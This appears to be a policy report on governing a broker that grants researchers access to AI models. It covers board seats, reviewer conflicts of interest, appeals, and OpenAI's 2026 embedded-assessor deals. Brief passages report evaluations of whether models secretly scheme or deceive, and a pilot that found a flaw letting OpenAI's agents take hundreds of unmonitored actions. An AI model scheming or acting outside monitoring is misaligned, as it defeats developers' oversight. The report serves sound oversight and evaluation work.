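When a decision depends on secrets, the broker can let a few outsiders who have passed security checks and signed confidentiality agreements read the files. They would publish their conclusions about the broker's fairness but leave out the technical details. Anthropic's agreement with METR, which allows the company only narrow redactions, already works somewhat like this.

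Inspectors could check a random sample of files instead of reading them all. Suppose a broker denies 48 requests in a year and five of the denials are unjustified. An inspector who picks 20 of the files at random has a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one of the five. That figure does not apply if the broker picks the files.

The inspectors would need good records. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House framework requires detailed logs of who gains access to the models developers submit. Such logs help with security, but an inspector checking for fairness would also need records of the refused requests and the reasons officials gave at the time.

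Under inspection, researchers have to trust people they did not choose to review files they cannot see. They will have more reason to trust inspectors who do not depend on the broker or a developer for their next contract. Inspection also comes too late for most applicants. If a report finds that 19 of 20 refusals were sound, it does not help the researcher who was wrongly refused unless she can appeal.

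## Whether user seats change what an institution does

Supporters of reserved seats expect researchers' votes to change a broker's decisions. People who prefer advisory committees or published registers suspect that three researchers on a nine-member board would mostly add legitimacy to whatever the other six wanted. Nobody has tested this at an AI access broker, since hardly any exist. The closest evidence comes from companies, clinics and hospitals that gave formal power to workers or patients.

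### A third of the votes

The most rigorous study concerns German companies, which have two boards. A management board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints and dismisses the executives on it, sets their pay and often approves large investments. Until 1994, nearly every stock corporation had to let its workers elect at least a third of the supervisory board. Under a law change that year, corporations founded on or after August 10 could have worker-elected members only if they had more than 500 employees, while older ones had to keep theirs.

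A company founded in 1993 is otherwise much like one founded in 1995, so the change worked almost like an experiment. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019) compared 229 stock corporations founded within two years of the cutoff, using social security records of what the companies paid. They found no sign that founders had rushed or delayed their paperwork to fall on one side of it.

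Worker seats made no measurable difference to pay. Depending on the method, companies with worker seats paid comparable workers between 0.4 and 2.3 percent more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main estimates rule out a gain above 4 percent. Pay was also no more closely tied to a company's productivity where workers had seats. Companies with worker seats may invest more. They had over 50 percent more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, but the margin of error is so wide that the true difference could be close to zero.

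Jäger and colleagues suggest three reasons for the result on pay. Shareholders' representatives always keep control of the board, the supervisory board does not set wages directly, and worker members have a legal duty to the company rather than to their colleagues. All three could apply to a broker. Three researchers on a board of nine would have the same one-third share, the board would usually leave individual applications to staff, and a charter might well require its members to serve the public. This evidence suggests that a third of the seats would probably not win researchers something that the other members oppose and the board does not directly control. Researchers might do better on matters that the board decides and where interests overlap, such as hiring more staff to clear a backlog.

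A larger share of seats might achieve more, but the evidence is weaker. An older study that Jäger and colleagues cite found that wages rose 6 percent after a 1951 law gave workers half the board seats in German mining, iron and steel. That study compared whole industries, so other changes in coal and steel in the 1950s could explain the rise. Another study found only small effects on labor costs from a 1976 law that gave workers half the seats at other large companies, with the chair usually breaking ties for the shareholders.

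### A majority of the votes

American community health centers, which treat patients regardless of ability to pay, go further than any German company. HRSA, the federal agency that funds them, requires patients to control their boards. Under its *Chapter 20*, a board must have 9 to 25 members, at least 51 percent of them patients. As a group, those patients must reflect the demographics of the people the center serves.

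In *Consumer governance and the provision of enabling services*, Wright (2012) examined whether centers with more patients on their boards provided more "enabling services", the nonclinical help that makes care easier to get. These services are a sensible measure because patients want them and centers typically aren't paid for them. Wright combined data on services from 2002 to 2007 with lists of board members from grant applications.

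The proportion of patients on the board had no effect on the range of services. Centers did offer a wider range when a larger proportion of the executive committee, a smaller group that leads the board, resembled the typical patient. Neither proportion affected the volume of services, and Wright concluded that patient governance played a small role.

The link between these results may not be causal. A center already committed to poor patients might both promote them to its executive committee and offer more services. Because the law gives patients a majority almost everywhere, the study mostly compares larger majorities with smaller ones. It provides little evidence about what a board gains from its first few user members, which is what a new broker would want to know.

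Only a minority of board members also resemble the typical low-income patient, and those who do are less likely to lead. In *Do patients have a voice?*, Wright (2013) used four years of board data and found, as expected, that members with more prestige got the leading positions. Members who resembled typical patients were significantly less likely to chair the board or sit on its executive committee, and Wright warned that this could limit their influence because the leadership sets the agenda. Wright's later review, *Voices of the Vulnerable*, said that the assumptions behind patient-majority boards do not hold in practice.

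An AI broker could easily repeat this pattern. The term "researcher" covers both a professor whose laboratory has worked with a developer for years and a student whose only application failed, but the professor is much more likely to become chair. A broker that wants its researcher seats to matter should therefore look at who holds offices such as chair, as well as who fills the seats.

In the United States, a 19-member board of neighborhood residents, academics and health professionals sets policy for a public health research center at the Morehouse School of Medicine. Its bylaws give residents a permanent majority and require the chair, vice-chair and secretary to be residents. Yet the board has never split between residents and academics in a vote, according to *Contextualizing barriers and facilitators to scaling community-engaged research transformation*.

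That could mean the academics drop unpopular ideas before the meeting because they know they would lose, or that the residents go along with what the academics suggest. German supervisory boards also reportedly decide most things unanimously, so counting split votes is a poor way to measure influence. A broker could learn more by keeping the first draft of each important policy and comparing it with the version the board adopts. If researcher members keep asking for changes and the drafts never change, their seats probably give them little influence.

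### Who controls the meeting

English hospitals show that a formal power can achieve little when other people run the meeting. NHS foundation trusts, which run many of the public hospitals, have councils of about 30 governors, more than half of whom represent the public. The governors do not sit on the board of directors, but they appoint and can remove its chair and other nonexecutive members, which gives them much more power than an advisory committee has.

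Millar, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-regulation meets deliberation*, studied four trusts between 2012 and 2014. They watched nine council meetings, more than 21 hours in all, and interviewed eight governors and 57 board members. Executives filled most of each meeting with presentations and progress reports. Governors asked some questions and occasionally challenged a figure, but the chair would often thank them and say somebody was looking into it. When one governor objected that the governors did not own the hospital's new strategy, the chief executive replied that they absolutely did.

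Part of the problem was that governors had little time to question the people who run a hospital. Most trusts hold four council meetings a year, which add up to less than ten hours at the length Millar and colleagues observed. Many governors said they did not understand the performance data, and one asked for a single sheet summarizing it. New governors tended to keep quiet for the first two years of a three-year term. Millar and colleagues concluded that governors' input often served "largely symbolic purposes". An earlier study of four hospitals, *The new governance arrangements for NHS foundation trust hospitals*, also found that the trusts failed to deliver local accountability.

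The governors themselves thought they had influence. A broker should therefore be careful about judging its researcher seats by asking the people in them.

Governors get some things changed. A public governor who has served at two London trusts writes in LabourList's *Labour must not weaken democratic accountability in the NHS* (2026) that one governor spent nine months photographing parking problems and collecting evidence until there was a practical solution. At one of the trusts that Millar and colleagues studied, a governor touring the hospital heard complaints about transport, which was missing from the board's list of patients' priorities. A researcher on a broker's board might similarly notice that credits expire before a university finishes its legal review. These successes support involving users somewhere, but they didn't require the power to remove directors, and an advisory committee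 could have achieved them too.

Researchers would have an advantage over hospital governors because they can read a table of waiting times without training. They would still need time on the agenda. A charter could let any two researcher members add an item, require papers to be sent out a week before each meeting, and give researchers a place on any committee that plans the meetings. Longer terms would also help if new members do need two years to learn the role.

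### What users know and who helps them

User members can influence decisions when they know something the other members do not. The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, which funds stem cell research, resembles an access broker more than a hospital does, because it decides which research gets scarce resources. Patient advocates must hold 12 of its 29 board seats, and some also serve on the group that distributes grants, according to *Bringing prosocial values to translational, disease-specific stem cell research*. Jeff Sheehy, the group's vice-chair, who has HIV, described a reviewer dismissing a proposal because he doubted that anyone with HIV would take part. An advocate with HIV can answer that objection immediately. Sheehy's account plausibly explains how a seat might change a funding decision, but he was describing his own role, and the account does not include a count of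 the decisions that changed.

A user's expertise helps only if the committee wants to hear it. NICE advises the NHS on which drugs to pay for, and invites patients to its meetings as experts. Two of them, interviewed for *Decision making in NICE single technological appraisals*, felt they had not been needed. Another made a strong impression by explaining her illness and recovery in the committee's own terms. Researchers already use the same terms as a broker's reviewers, so they may find the reviewers easier to persuade. But researchers know less about what a developer can safely supply, and would depend on the broker's staff for that.

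In interviews for *Approaches to optimize patient and family engagement in hospital planning and improvement*, hospital employees and patient advisers also named skilled staff as something that makes patient committees work, along with votes on board committees and chairs who made sure everyone spoke. One manager valued having a board member on the patient committee to carry its requests upward, so that they were not just "minuted in a meeting and then never done". These are opinions from people involved in the work, and nobody measured whether hospitals with such arrangements made different decisions.

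The German data weakly point in the same direction. Worker board members usually also serve on a works council, an elected body that deals with managers about working conditions. In industries where works councils were common, the estimated effect of board seats on wages was somewhat larger, though too uncertain to rely on. A researcher on a broker's board might likewise achieve more if a user committee supported her, because she could bring the board a problem that thirty applicants had reported instead of one she had met herself.

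Comparable studies of data access committees and the boards of scientific facilities are hard to find. The study of METADAC, the British data access committee, comes closest, but it did not count the decisions that changed. None of this evidence shows that researchers with votes get better decisions from an access body than researchers who only advise it.

### What a board vote cannot bind

Outsiders can sometimes undo what user members of a board have gained. England's hospital governors have existed since 2004, and a bill now before Parliament would end the requirement to have them. It would also move the power to appoint foundation trust boards from the governors to the health secretary, according to Nuffield Trust's *What does the health bill do* (2026). The government argues in its *Health bill providers fact sheet* that trusts need more freedom to suit their own communities, and says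 they may keep the parts of the old arrangement that work. The bill had passed from the Commons to the Lords by mid-November, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026).

A broker has to worry more about the developers that supply its models than about Parliament. If its board votes to offer fine-tuning to any qualified applicant, a developer can refuse, delay, or let its agreement with the broker expire, no matter how the researchers on the board voted. Even Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had government backing, could not always get access to new models before their release.

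German shareholders had no such exit, because a stock corporation founded before the cutoff could not remove its worker board members by registering again as a new company. Germany's constitutional court upheld this rule in 2014. The study therefore measured the effects of worker seats that owners had to accept. A developer does not have to accept a broker's board unless a law or contract requires it to.

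Jäger and colleagues found that investment did not fall in German companies whose workers shared control. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that owners would stop investing in such companies because the workers would take the returns. But the German workers had not won higher pay, so the owners had little reason to hold back. By Jensen and Meckling's reasoning, developers might supply fewer models to a broker that researchers helped to run. We cannot infer from the German result how a developer would react to a board that did force it to give deeper access.

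Researchers on the board would have to weigh that risk before voting. Suppose one developer's models support 150 of the broker's projects, and a proposed rule would get deeper access for 40 of them if the developer accepts it. If the developer withdraws instead, all 150 lose access. Counting each gain and loss equally, the rule is worth proposing only if the chance of withdrawal is below 21 percent (40 divided by 190). If the developer supports only 60 projects, the threshold rises to 40 percent. Losing access altogether is probably worse than missing an upgrade, so the real thresholds should be lower.

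A broker that works with several developers can take more risks with each of them. This does not help, for example, a researcher studying how Claude behaves, who cannot do the same study on a rival's model.

Researchers' votes should matter most where the broker can act without a developer's help:

| Board decision | Can the broker carry it out alone? |
|---|---|
| Review first-time applicants sooner | Yes |
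| Give written reasons for the broker's own refusals | Yes, apart from details it has promised to keep secret |
| Give API credits to a developer's critics | Only if the agreement lets the broker choose who receives them |
| Offer fine-tuning or white-box access | No, the developer has to supply it |
| Protect a red team's account from suspension | No, unless the developer has agreed to it |

Researchers have complained about most of the things in this table. The broker could fix silence and unexplained refusals by itself, but for the rest, its agreement with the developer matters more than the number of researchers on the board. That agreement could require the developer to give a year's notice before withdrawing and to let projects already under way finish. A developer that lost a vote could still leave, but researchers would have a year to negotiate or find another supplier.

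## Whether researchers can judge one another's applications fairly

Only people who do similar work can fully understand a request to fine-tune a model so that it hides its abilities from testers. In a small field, these people are likely to include the applicant's rivals and coauthors, as well as former employees of the model's developer. If the broker excludes all of them, its reviewers will be impartial but may not understand what they are approving.

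### Kinds of conflict

A conflict of interest is a reason, apart from the merits of a request, for a reviewer to want it to succeed or fail. At an access broker it could take four forms:

- **Financial:** the reviewer owns shares in the developer, consults for it, or runs a laboratory on its grants.
- **Professional:** the reviewer is working on the same question as the applicant, or has written papers with her.
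- **Personal:** the reviewer is the applicant's friend, spouse or former supervisor, or has fallen out with her.
- **Institutional:** the reviewer's university would benefit from the project, or is hoping for a donation from the developer.

A reviewer who is the applicant's rival can send a request back for revisions, which may delay it long enough for the rival to publish first. Some data owners on Vivli openly refuse requests that compete with their own papers, but a reviewer can hide the same motive by calling the method weak. The rival also learns the applicant's plans by reading the proposal, so the broker has to check for conflicts of interest before sending it out.

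### Rules from mild to strict

The mildest rule requires reviewers to declare their interests and their colleagues to take them into account. For example, when Mother Jones criticized OpenAI's arrangement with outside assessors, it told readers that its parent organization had sued OpenAI for copyright violations. Disclosure takes almost no effort and excludes no experts. But a reviewer who has declared an interest still votes, and the rest of the panel has to guess how far to discount her opinion.

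A recused reviewer should miss the discussion as well as the vote, since people may hesitate to criticize a proposal in front of the applicant's coauthor. The chair should decide who steps aside, because reviewers are poor judges of their own impartiality. Recusal works well for a conflict with one applicant, but badly for a reviewer whose laboratory depends on a developer that supplies half the models people ask for.

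Waiting periods address conflicts of interest that arise when people change jobs. Under a two-year rule, a reviewer who left OpenAI in January 2026 could not judge requests for its models until January 2028. If she kept her OpenAI shares, she would also have an interest in requests for competitors' models. A waiting period can also stop reviewers from joining a developer soon after ruling on requests for its models. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

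A stricter rule would bar reviewers who hold shares in a developer or receive funding from one, even if they disclose the interest and sit out the decisions it affects. A ban on shares is fairly easy to justify, although shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell. A ban on funding is much harder to justify, because if free credits from a developer counted as funding, no current user of the broker's service could review. A workable rule might allow the standard $1,000 of credits, which many researchers can apply for, and bar salaries, consulting fees and larger grants. Even that rule would exclude some good reviewers, since, as Hatheway noted, many academics rely on corporate partnerships for computing power.

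The broker can also hide applicants' names from all its reviewers. This protects against undeclared friendships and grudges, but it makes applicants' records harder to check.

### When recusals stop a decision

A panel of seven with a quorum of five can decide a request only if at least five members take part. If two members recuse themselves, three of the remaining five can approve the request. If a third member recuses themselves, the panel cannot decide.

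How often this happens depends on how common conflicts are. The table assumes that each member is equally likely to have a conflict and that the panel receives 240 requests a year.

| Chance that a given member has a conflict | Chance that at least three of seven do | Requests stalled in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 6 |
| 20% | 15% | 36 |
| 30% | 35% | 85 |

The calculation treats the seven members' conflicts as unrelated. In practice, one developer may fund several members, which would probably stall more requests at the lowest rate in the table. The stalled requests would come mostly from well-connected applicants and from small fields where everyone has worked with everyone else.

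A broker would do better to train more reviewers than to lower the quorum to three, which would let two people approve access to a model's internals. With a pool of 12 reviewers, each with a 20 percent chance of a conflict, the broker would fail to find five for only about one request in 1,700. A larger pool also makes it harder for an applicant to exclude a strict reviewer by adding that reviewer's coauthor to the team.

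### What reviewers know about their own field

Conflicted reviewers contribute knowledge as well as bias, which makes strict rules harder to choose. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), a study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health, provides the best evidence of this. It found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

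In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an earlier draft, Li (2013) linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that had judged them. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so a comparison of applicants who had many related reviewers with those who had few would have been skewed by differences in quality. But the committees had both permanent members, who served four-year terms, and temporary members, who had similar qualifications but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. According to the appendix, such applicants differ little in measured quality, which supports the comparison.

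In the draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, for example from 20 percent to about 20.6 percent. That increase could come from bias or from knowledge. To tell which, Li also needed to know which applications deserved funding. Biased reviewers would help every applicant in their field, while better-informed reviewers would help strong applications and hurt weak ones.

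The quality of rejected projects is hard to measure, because research that was never done has no citations to count. But applicants for these large grants often submitted nearly finished research and published it whether or not they won. Li therefore matched the titles of applications to papers the same scientists published soon afterward, and counted the citations. Related reviewers favored their own field, but they were also better at telling its strong applications from its weak ones.

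Li estimated that excluding closely related researchers from the process would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). A broker might accept this small loss if stricter rules persuaded more people to apply. The estimate leaves out people who never apply, but Li raised the problem of discouraged applicants in Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, where she asked whether a researcher who expected bias against her field would bother to write a good application.

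The result also covers only some of the conflicts that worry applicants. Reviewers usually cite work they think is worth citing, so Li's measure would miss a rival who refuses to cite the applicant at all. It also does not measure the effect of a reviewer's friendships or shares in a company. And citations show how useful a project was to other scientists, but an access panel also has to judge whether the team can keep a dangerous method secret.

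A different experiment suggests that reviewers can be too hard on their own field. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to medical research proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. They could not see who had written the proposals, so they could not favor applicants by name. Perhaps specialists notice faults that others miss. That is useful if the faults are real, but it puts a proposal at a disadvantage if its reviewers are the only specialists on the panel.

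These studies support keeping people from the applicant's field on the panel but not letting them decide alone. For a request about deception in models, a broker could use two reviewers who study deception and three who study other aspects of AI safety. Recent coauthors, colleagues at the same institution and people with money at stake should still recuse themselves, since neither study shows that their advice is worth the risk. Applicants could also ask the broker to exclude one or two named rivals, and the broker would not need to tell those rivals.

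### Hiding applicants' names

The Hubble Space Telescope offers a good test of hiding applicants' names because, like an access broker, it gets far more requests than it can grant. The Space Telescope Science Institute, which allocates observing time, had noticed that year after year, proposals led by men succeeded more often than those led by women. Smaller changes, such as printing only initials, had made little difference. In 2018 the institute removed names from the proposals and told applicants to describe their earlier work as if someone else had done it. Reviewers saw each team's qualifications only after ranking the science.

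In that first round, 12 of 138 proposals led by women succeeded (8.7 percent), compared with 28 of 351 led by men (8.0 percent). This reversed the old pattern, but if one of the women's awards had gone to a man, men would again have had the higher rate. Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk provide stronger evidence from 16 rounds of Hubble applications. They found that male reviewers had scored women's proposals lower than men's, and that this difference shrank when reviewers could no longer see the names.

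The comparison is between years, so other changes could have contributed, such as reviewers' growing awareness of the problem. It also concerns gender, while AI researchers have mostly complained about personal connections. Still, a reviewer who doesn't know whose proposal she is reading will find it harder to favor a friend.

Hiding applicants' names would be harder for AI brokers than it was for Hubble. An unknown team can at worst waste a telescope's observing time, but giving it access to a model's internals could be dangerous. The broker's staff could verify the applicants' identity and security arrangements, while the panel judges the question and method without names. For deeper access, the panel would see the team's record after ranking the proposals, as at Hubble, and would have to explain in writing why the record changed any decision.

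Even when names are hidden, reviewers will sometimes guess who wrote a proposal, especially if only two laboratories own the necessary software. Hiding names also does nothing about a rival who objects to the topic. It is therefore a useful addition to recusal but cannot replace it.

### Developers choosing their own assessors

All these rules concern conflicts of interest between researchers. The developer also has a conflict of interest when it helps choose who examines its models. It may have good reasons to reject a particular person, but it also benefits if the examination finds nothing embarrassing.

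OpenAI worked with outside testers before it let assessors into its offices. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, the company said it reported the testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Its November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce let the assessors publish findings themselves. But OpenAI chose these organizations and contracted with them directly, without a broker to take applications, check for conflicts or set the terms.

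Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, examining how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

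Other terms favor the assessor. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Transluce has editorial control of its report and will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of nonpublic information, and Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

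Apollo's terms differ. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. According to statements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

The rules on talking to staff are stricter. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These rules would give an employee reason to hesitate before quietly reporting a problem.

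METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. A possible buyer is still an awkward client for an independent assessor, and a broker would need a rule on whether past or current takeover talks disqualify an assessor.

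### The criticism and OpenAI's answer

Critics object most to OpenAI's control over the evidence. Von Arx, who had complained about the limits on interviews, argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Even an honest assessor can miss the most important question if it has agreed to answer a different one. thezvi pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

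Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticized the terms. One, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors got real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". The three know the company's procedures well, but their dismissal gives them a personal conflict. thezvi adds that OpenAI had ostensibly fired them over inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration, which could make current employees more cautious with the assessors.

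OpenAI pointed to the lack of standards and the option of asking for more interviews. It also told Boise State Public Radio that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. It says it wrote its protocols with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security and confidentiality while protecting their independence.

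Some of this caution is reasonable. AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to competitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An assessor who recently had ties to a rival, or plans to join one, has a real conflict of interest, and OpenAI may be the only party that knows which information the rival would want.

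An earlier pilot also shows that outsiders can find serious problems under restrictive terms. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. CNA reported that they expected more openness in future, and the November terms provide some.

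OpenAI does not appear to have chosen only assessors who will praise it. But because the company controls the selection process, outsiders cannot tell whether a favorable report reflects a safe model or a carefully chosen question. Assessors who want to be invited again also have a reason to be tactful, even if they are unpaid. Apollo Research argued on November 8 that evaluators need persistent, deep access to check whether models are secretly scheming. It is about to do that work under a four-month agreement whose extension will presumably depend on OpenAI.

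### What a broker's rules would have to change

A broker would have to take over the choices in which OpenAI has an interest, while leaving the company able to protect its secrets:

| Choice | Terms in November 2026 | Possible rule for a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Which organizations take part | OpenAI chose four | The broker holds an open call and chooses |
| Who joins the team | OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff | OpenAI can object to a person for a stated security reason or conflict; the broker decides |
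| Which employees assessors can meet | OpenAI pre-approves Apollo's contacts | Assessors can approach anyone who works on the system, within agreed limits on topics |
| Whether to widen access | OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests | The broker decides, up to a maximum in its agreement with OpenAI |
| Who covers the costs | OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing | Developers pay into a shared fund that the broker controls |

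The shared fund would help most with repeat business, because an assessor that criticized OpenAI could still get its next project from the broker, perhaps at another developer. The broker would then become the client that assessors want to please, so its staff would need the same rules on shares, funding and future jobs.

OpenAI would have to agree to all this in advance, and it might reasonably refuse to let a broker overrule it on security. A compromise would be to let the company make the final veto over individuals but require it to tell the broker why. Few people would object if OpenAI then rejected one person out of six for a recent job at a competitor. But if it rejected five, including everyone who had published criticism of the company, the broker could report the number and decline to call the assessment independent.

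## Who checks the broker: appeals and independent reviews

A broker that takes over decisions from developers will make mistakes of its own. Its annual report can give the number of requests it denied, but that number doesn't show whether the denials were right, and the people who made the decisions also wrote the report. Appeals and external reviews bring in other people. In an appeal, a new decision-maker reconsiders one denial or withdrawal of access. In an external review, people who neither work for the broker nor take direction from it examine its performance as a whole.

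### How an appeal works

A researcher cannot appeal effectively without knowing why the broker refused her. Suppose the broker turns down her request to fine-tune a model and says only that her security plan is "inadequate". She has to guess what the reviewers objected to. If the broker tells her that they thought she would keep the model on a shared laptop, she can point to the page that describes an isolated server.

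Appeals need deadlines for both sides. A researcher might have 30 days to appeal, and the broker 30 days to answer. Otherwise the broker can defeat an appeal by delaying, since a student's funding may run out before the answer comes.

Whoever decides an appeal should not have taken part in the first decision or report to anyone who did. At a small broker everyone reports to the director, so appeals would have to go to an outside panel, perhaps three researchers who follow the same recusal rules as the first reviewers. The panel should be able to replace the decision with its own, because first reviewers who are only asked to reconsider will often reach the same decision.

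The remedy should cover what the researcher lost, including time. Longpre and colleagues describe an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or justification, and because it gave no refunds, the artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars. Reopening the account would not return that money. An access broker that wrongly cuts off a project for two months should extend it by two months and replace any credits that expired.

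The broker should publish how many appeals it received, how many succeeded and on what grounds. If an appeal succeeds because a rule was faulty, the broker should reopen every denial based on that rule, since most of the other applicants will not have appealed.

An appeal panel cannot overturn a developer's refusal, but the developer could agree in advance to reconsider refusals when the panel asks.

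### The process proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues proposed an appeals process for developers unwilling to let anyone else decide on access. In early 2024, they surveyed seven developers' policies and found evidence of a way to appeal enforcement decisions at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Under this process, researchers register their project in advance, giving their affiliation, API key, timeline and any topics that would normally break the usage policy. If the developer's systems later flag the account, staff look for a registration, and the developer can suspend the account if there is none. Otherwise, staff check whether the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, whether the violations fit the registered plan, and whether the researcher has broken the rules on reporting vulnerabilities, for instance by publishing one without telling the developer first.

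A developer that still has concerns could suspend the account, but would have to explain why to the researcher's supervisor or institution. The researcher could appeal, ideally to an impartial, independent reviewer who applies documented criteria within a fair period, such as 30 days. If necessary, the developer could ask the researcher's university whether it stands by the work. The developer would reinstate anyone it had penalized for good-faith research, and would make its criteria and outcomes visible so that other researchers could press it to change bad decisions.

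Registration is the best part of this proposal. A jailbreak attempt looks much the same whoever makes it, but an attacker would struggle to produce afterward a research plan filed a month earlier. The proposal's weak point is that it relies on institutions. An independent researcher has no head of department to vouch for her, and a doctoral student may not want her university to hear about a suspension before she has had a chance to contest it. A broker could let applicants name any two qualified people as references, and contact them only with the applicant's consent.

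### Trusted Access for Cyber

In August 2026 some users of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program lost their access and could not appeal. The program, also called Daybreak, lets approved users do security work that OpenAI's models would otherwise often refuse. It raises a problem of trust similar to the one in granting access to study the models themselves, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. The Blue tier is open to individuals and covers defensive work such as analyzing malware. The Red tier is for approved organizations and covers more dangerous work, such as developing exploits. OpenAI decides on access by weighing factors such as the applicant's identity, the risks and the intended use.

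TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported the two new tiers on August 11. On August 19, people who had already passed OpenAI's checks began to report that their Blue access was gone. In the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user had lost it after a day and another after more than a month. Several said they had received no notice. OpenAI then posted that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users" and that it had emailed them a way to verify themselves again.

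This did not work for several people in the thread. One applied again as instructed and got a message that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. According to this user, support staff confirmed that a technical issue had caused the loss of the original approval, but said they could not restore it or change the new result. Another user failed three times and then could no longer start the process.

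OpenAI has since apologized on its help page, writing "This was our error". It says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. OpenAI does not make clear what the error was. It may have approved people it should have checked more carefully, in which case it was sensible to check them again. Or it may have removed valid approvals, in which case it should have restored them. Either way, the affected users had to apply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

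Applying again is much worse for the user than appealing. In an appeal, someone checks whether the original decision was right. In a new application, the user has to prove everything again, under rules that may have become stricter, and nobody has to examine what went wrong the first time.

Users also had this difficulty outside the August incident. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. In July, according to *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user who had lost access over a change of payment plan received an email with instructions to contact support about any error. Support replied that it could not override the result. A user in another thread, *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, reported getting the same answer about a problem that had begun in mid-July.

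A user who posted in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* had completed an identity check run by an outside company, Persona, but OpenAI's system had recorded a failure. The user asked only whether OpenAI's record matched Persona's, not for approval or the reasons for the failure. According to the user, support staff replied several times that overrides, explanations, retries and appeals were unavailable, which did not answer the question.

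These accounts come from people who had trouble, and users who quickly regained access had little reason to post. OpenAI did not say how many people it had cut off, so the threads cannot show how common the failures were. But the accounts match OpenAI's help page on the main point, that support staff could not correct a wrong result.

OpenAI has a reason to keep its checks private, since impostors could learn from them. An independent reviewer could still compare two records and answer yes or no. The reviewer could also have followed another user's suggestion in the August thread to examine the affected accounts as a group instead of treating each new rejection as unrelated to the original fault.

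### Why appeals are not enough

Suppose a broker denies 48 requests in a year, eight applicants appeal and four of them win. This 50% success rate can't be applied to all the denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The other 40 denials might all be sound or all be wrong. A year with no appeals would be just as hard to interpret, since applicants may be satisfied with their treatment or reluctant to annoy the broker.

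An external review avoids this problem because the reviewers choose which cases to examine.

### How an external review works

The first step is to decide who commissions the review, and it should be the funder or the board. If the broker's director chooses the reviewers and writes their questions, the reviewers may never look at the work that is going badly. The NAIRR Task Force wanted an independent evaluator with experience of large research programs, under contract to the federal office that would supervise the operator. But its plan is inconsistent, because the timeline has the operator identify "its external evaluator" in coordination with that office, and an operator that helps choose its evaluator will probably not choose the harshest one.

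The next step is to fund the evaluation, preferably with money the broker cannot cut. The task force budgeted $5 million a year for evaluation, separate from the operator's funds. Over six years that comes to $30 million, a little over 1 percent of the $2.6 billion program.

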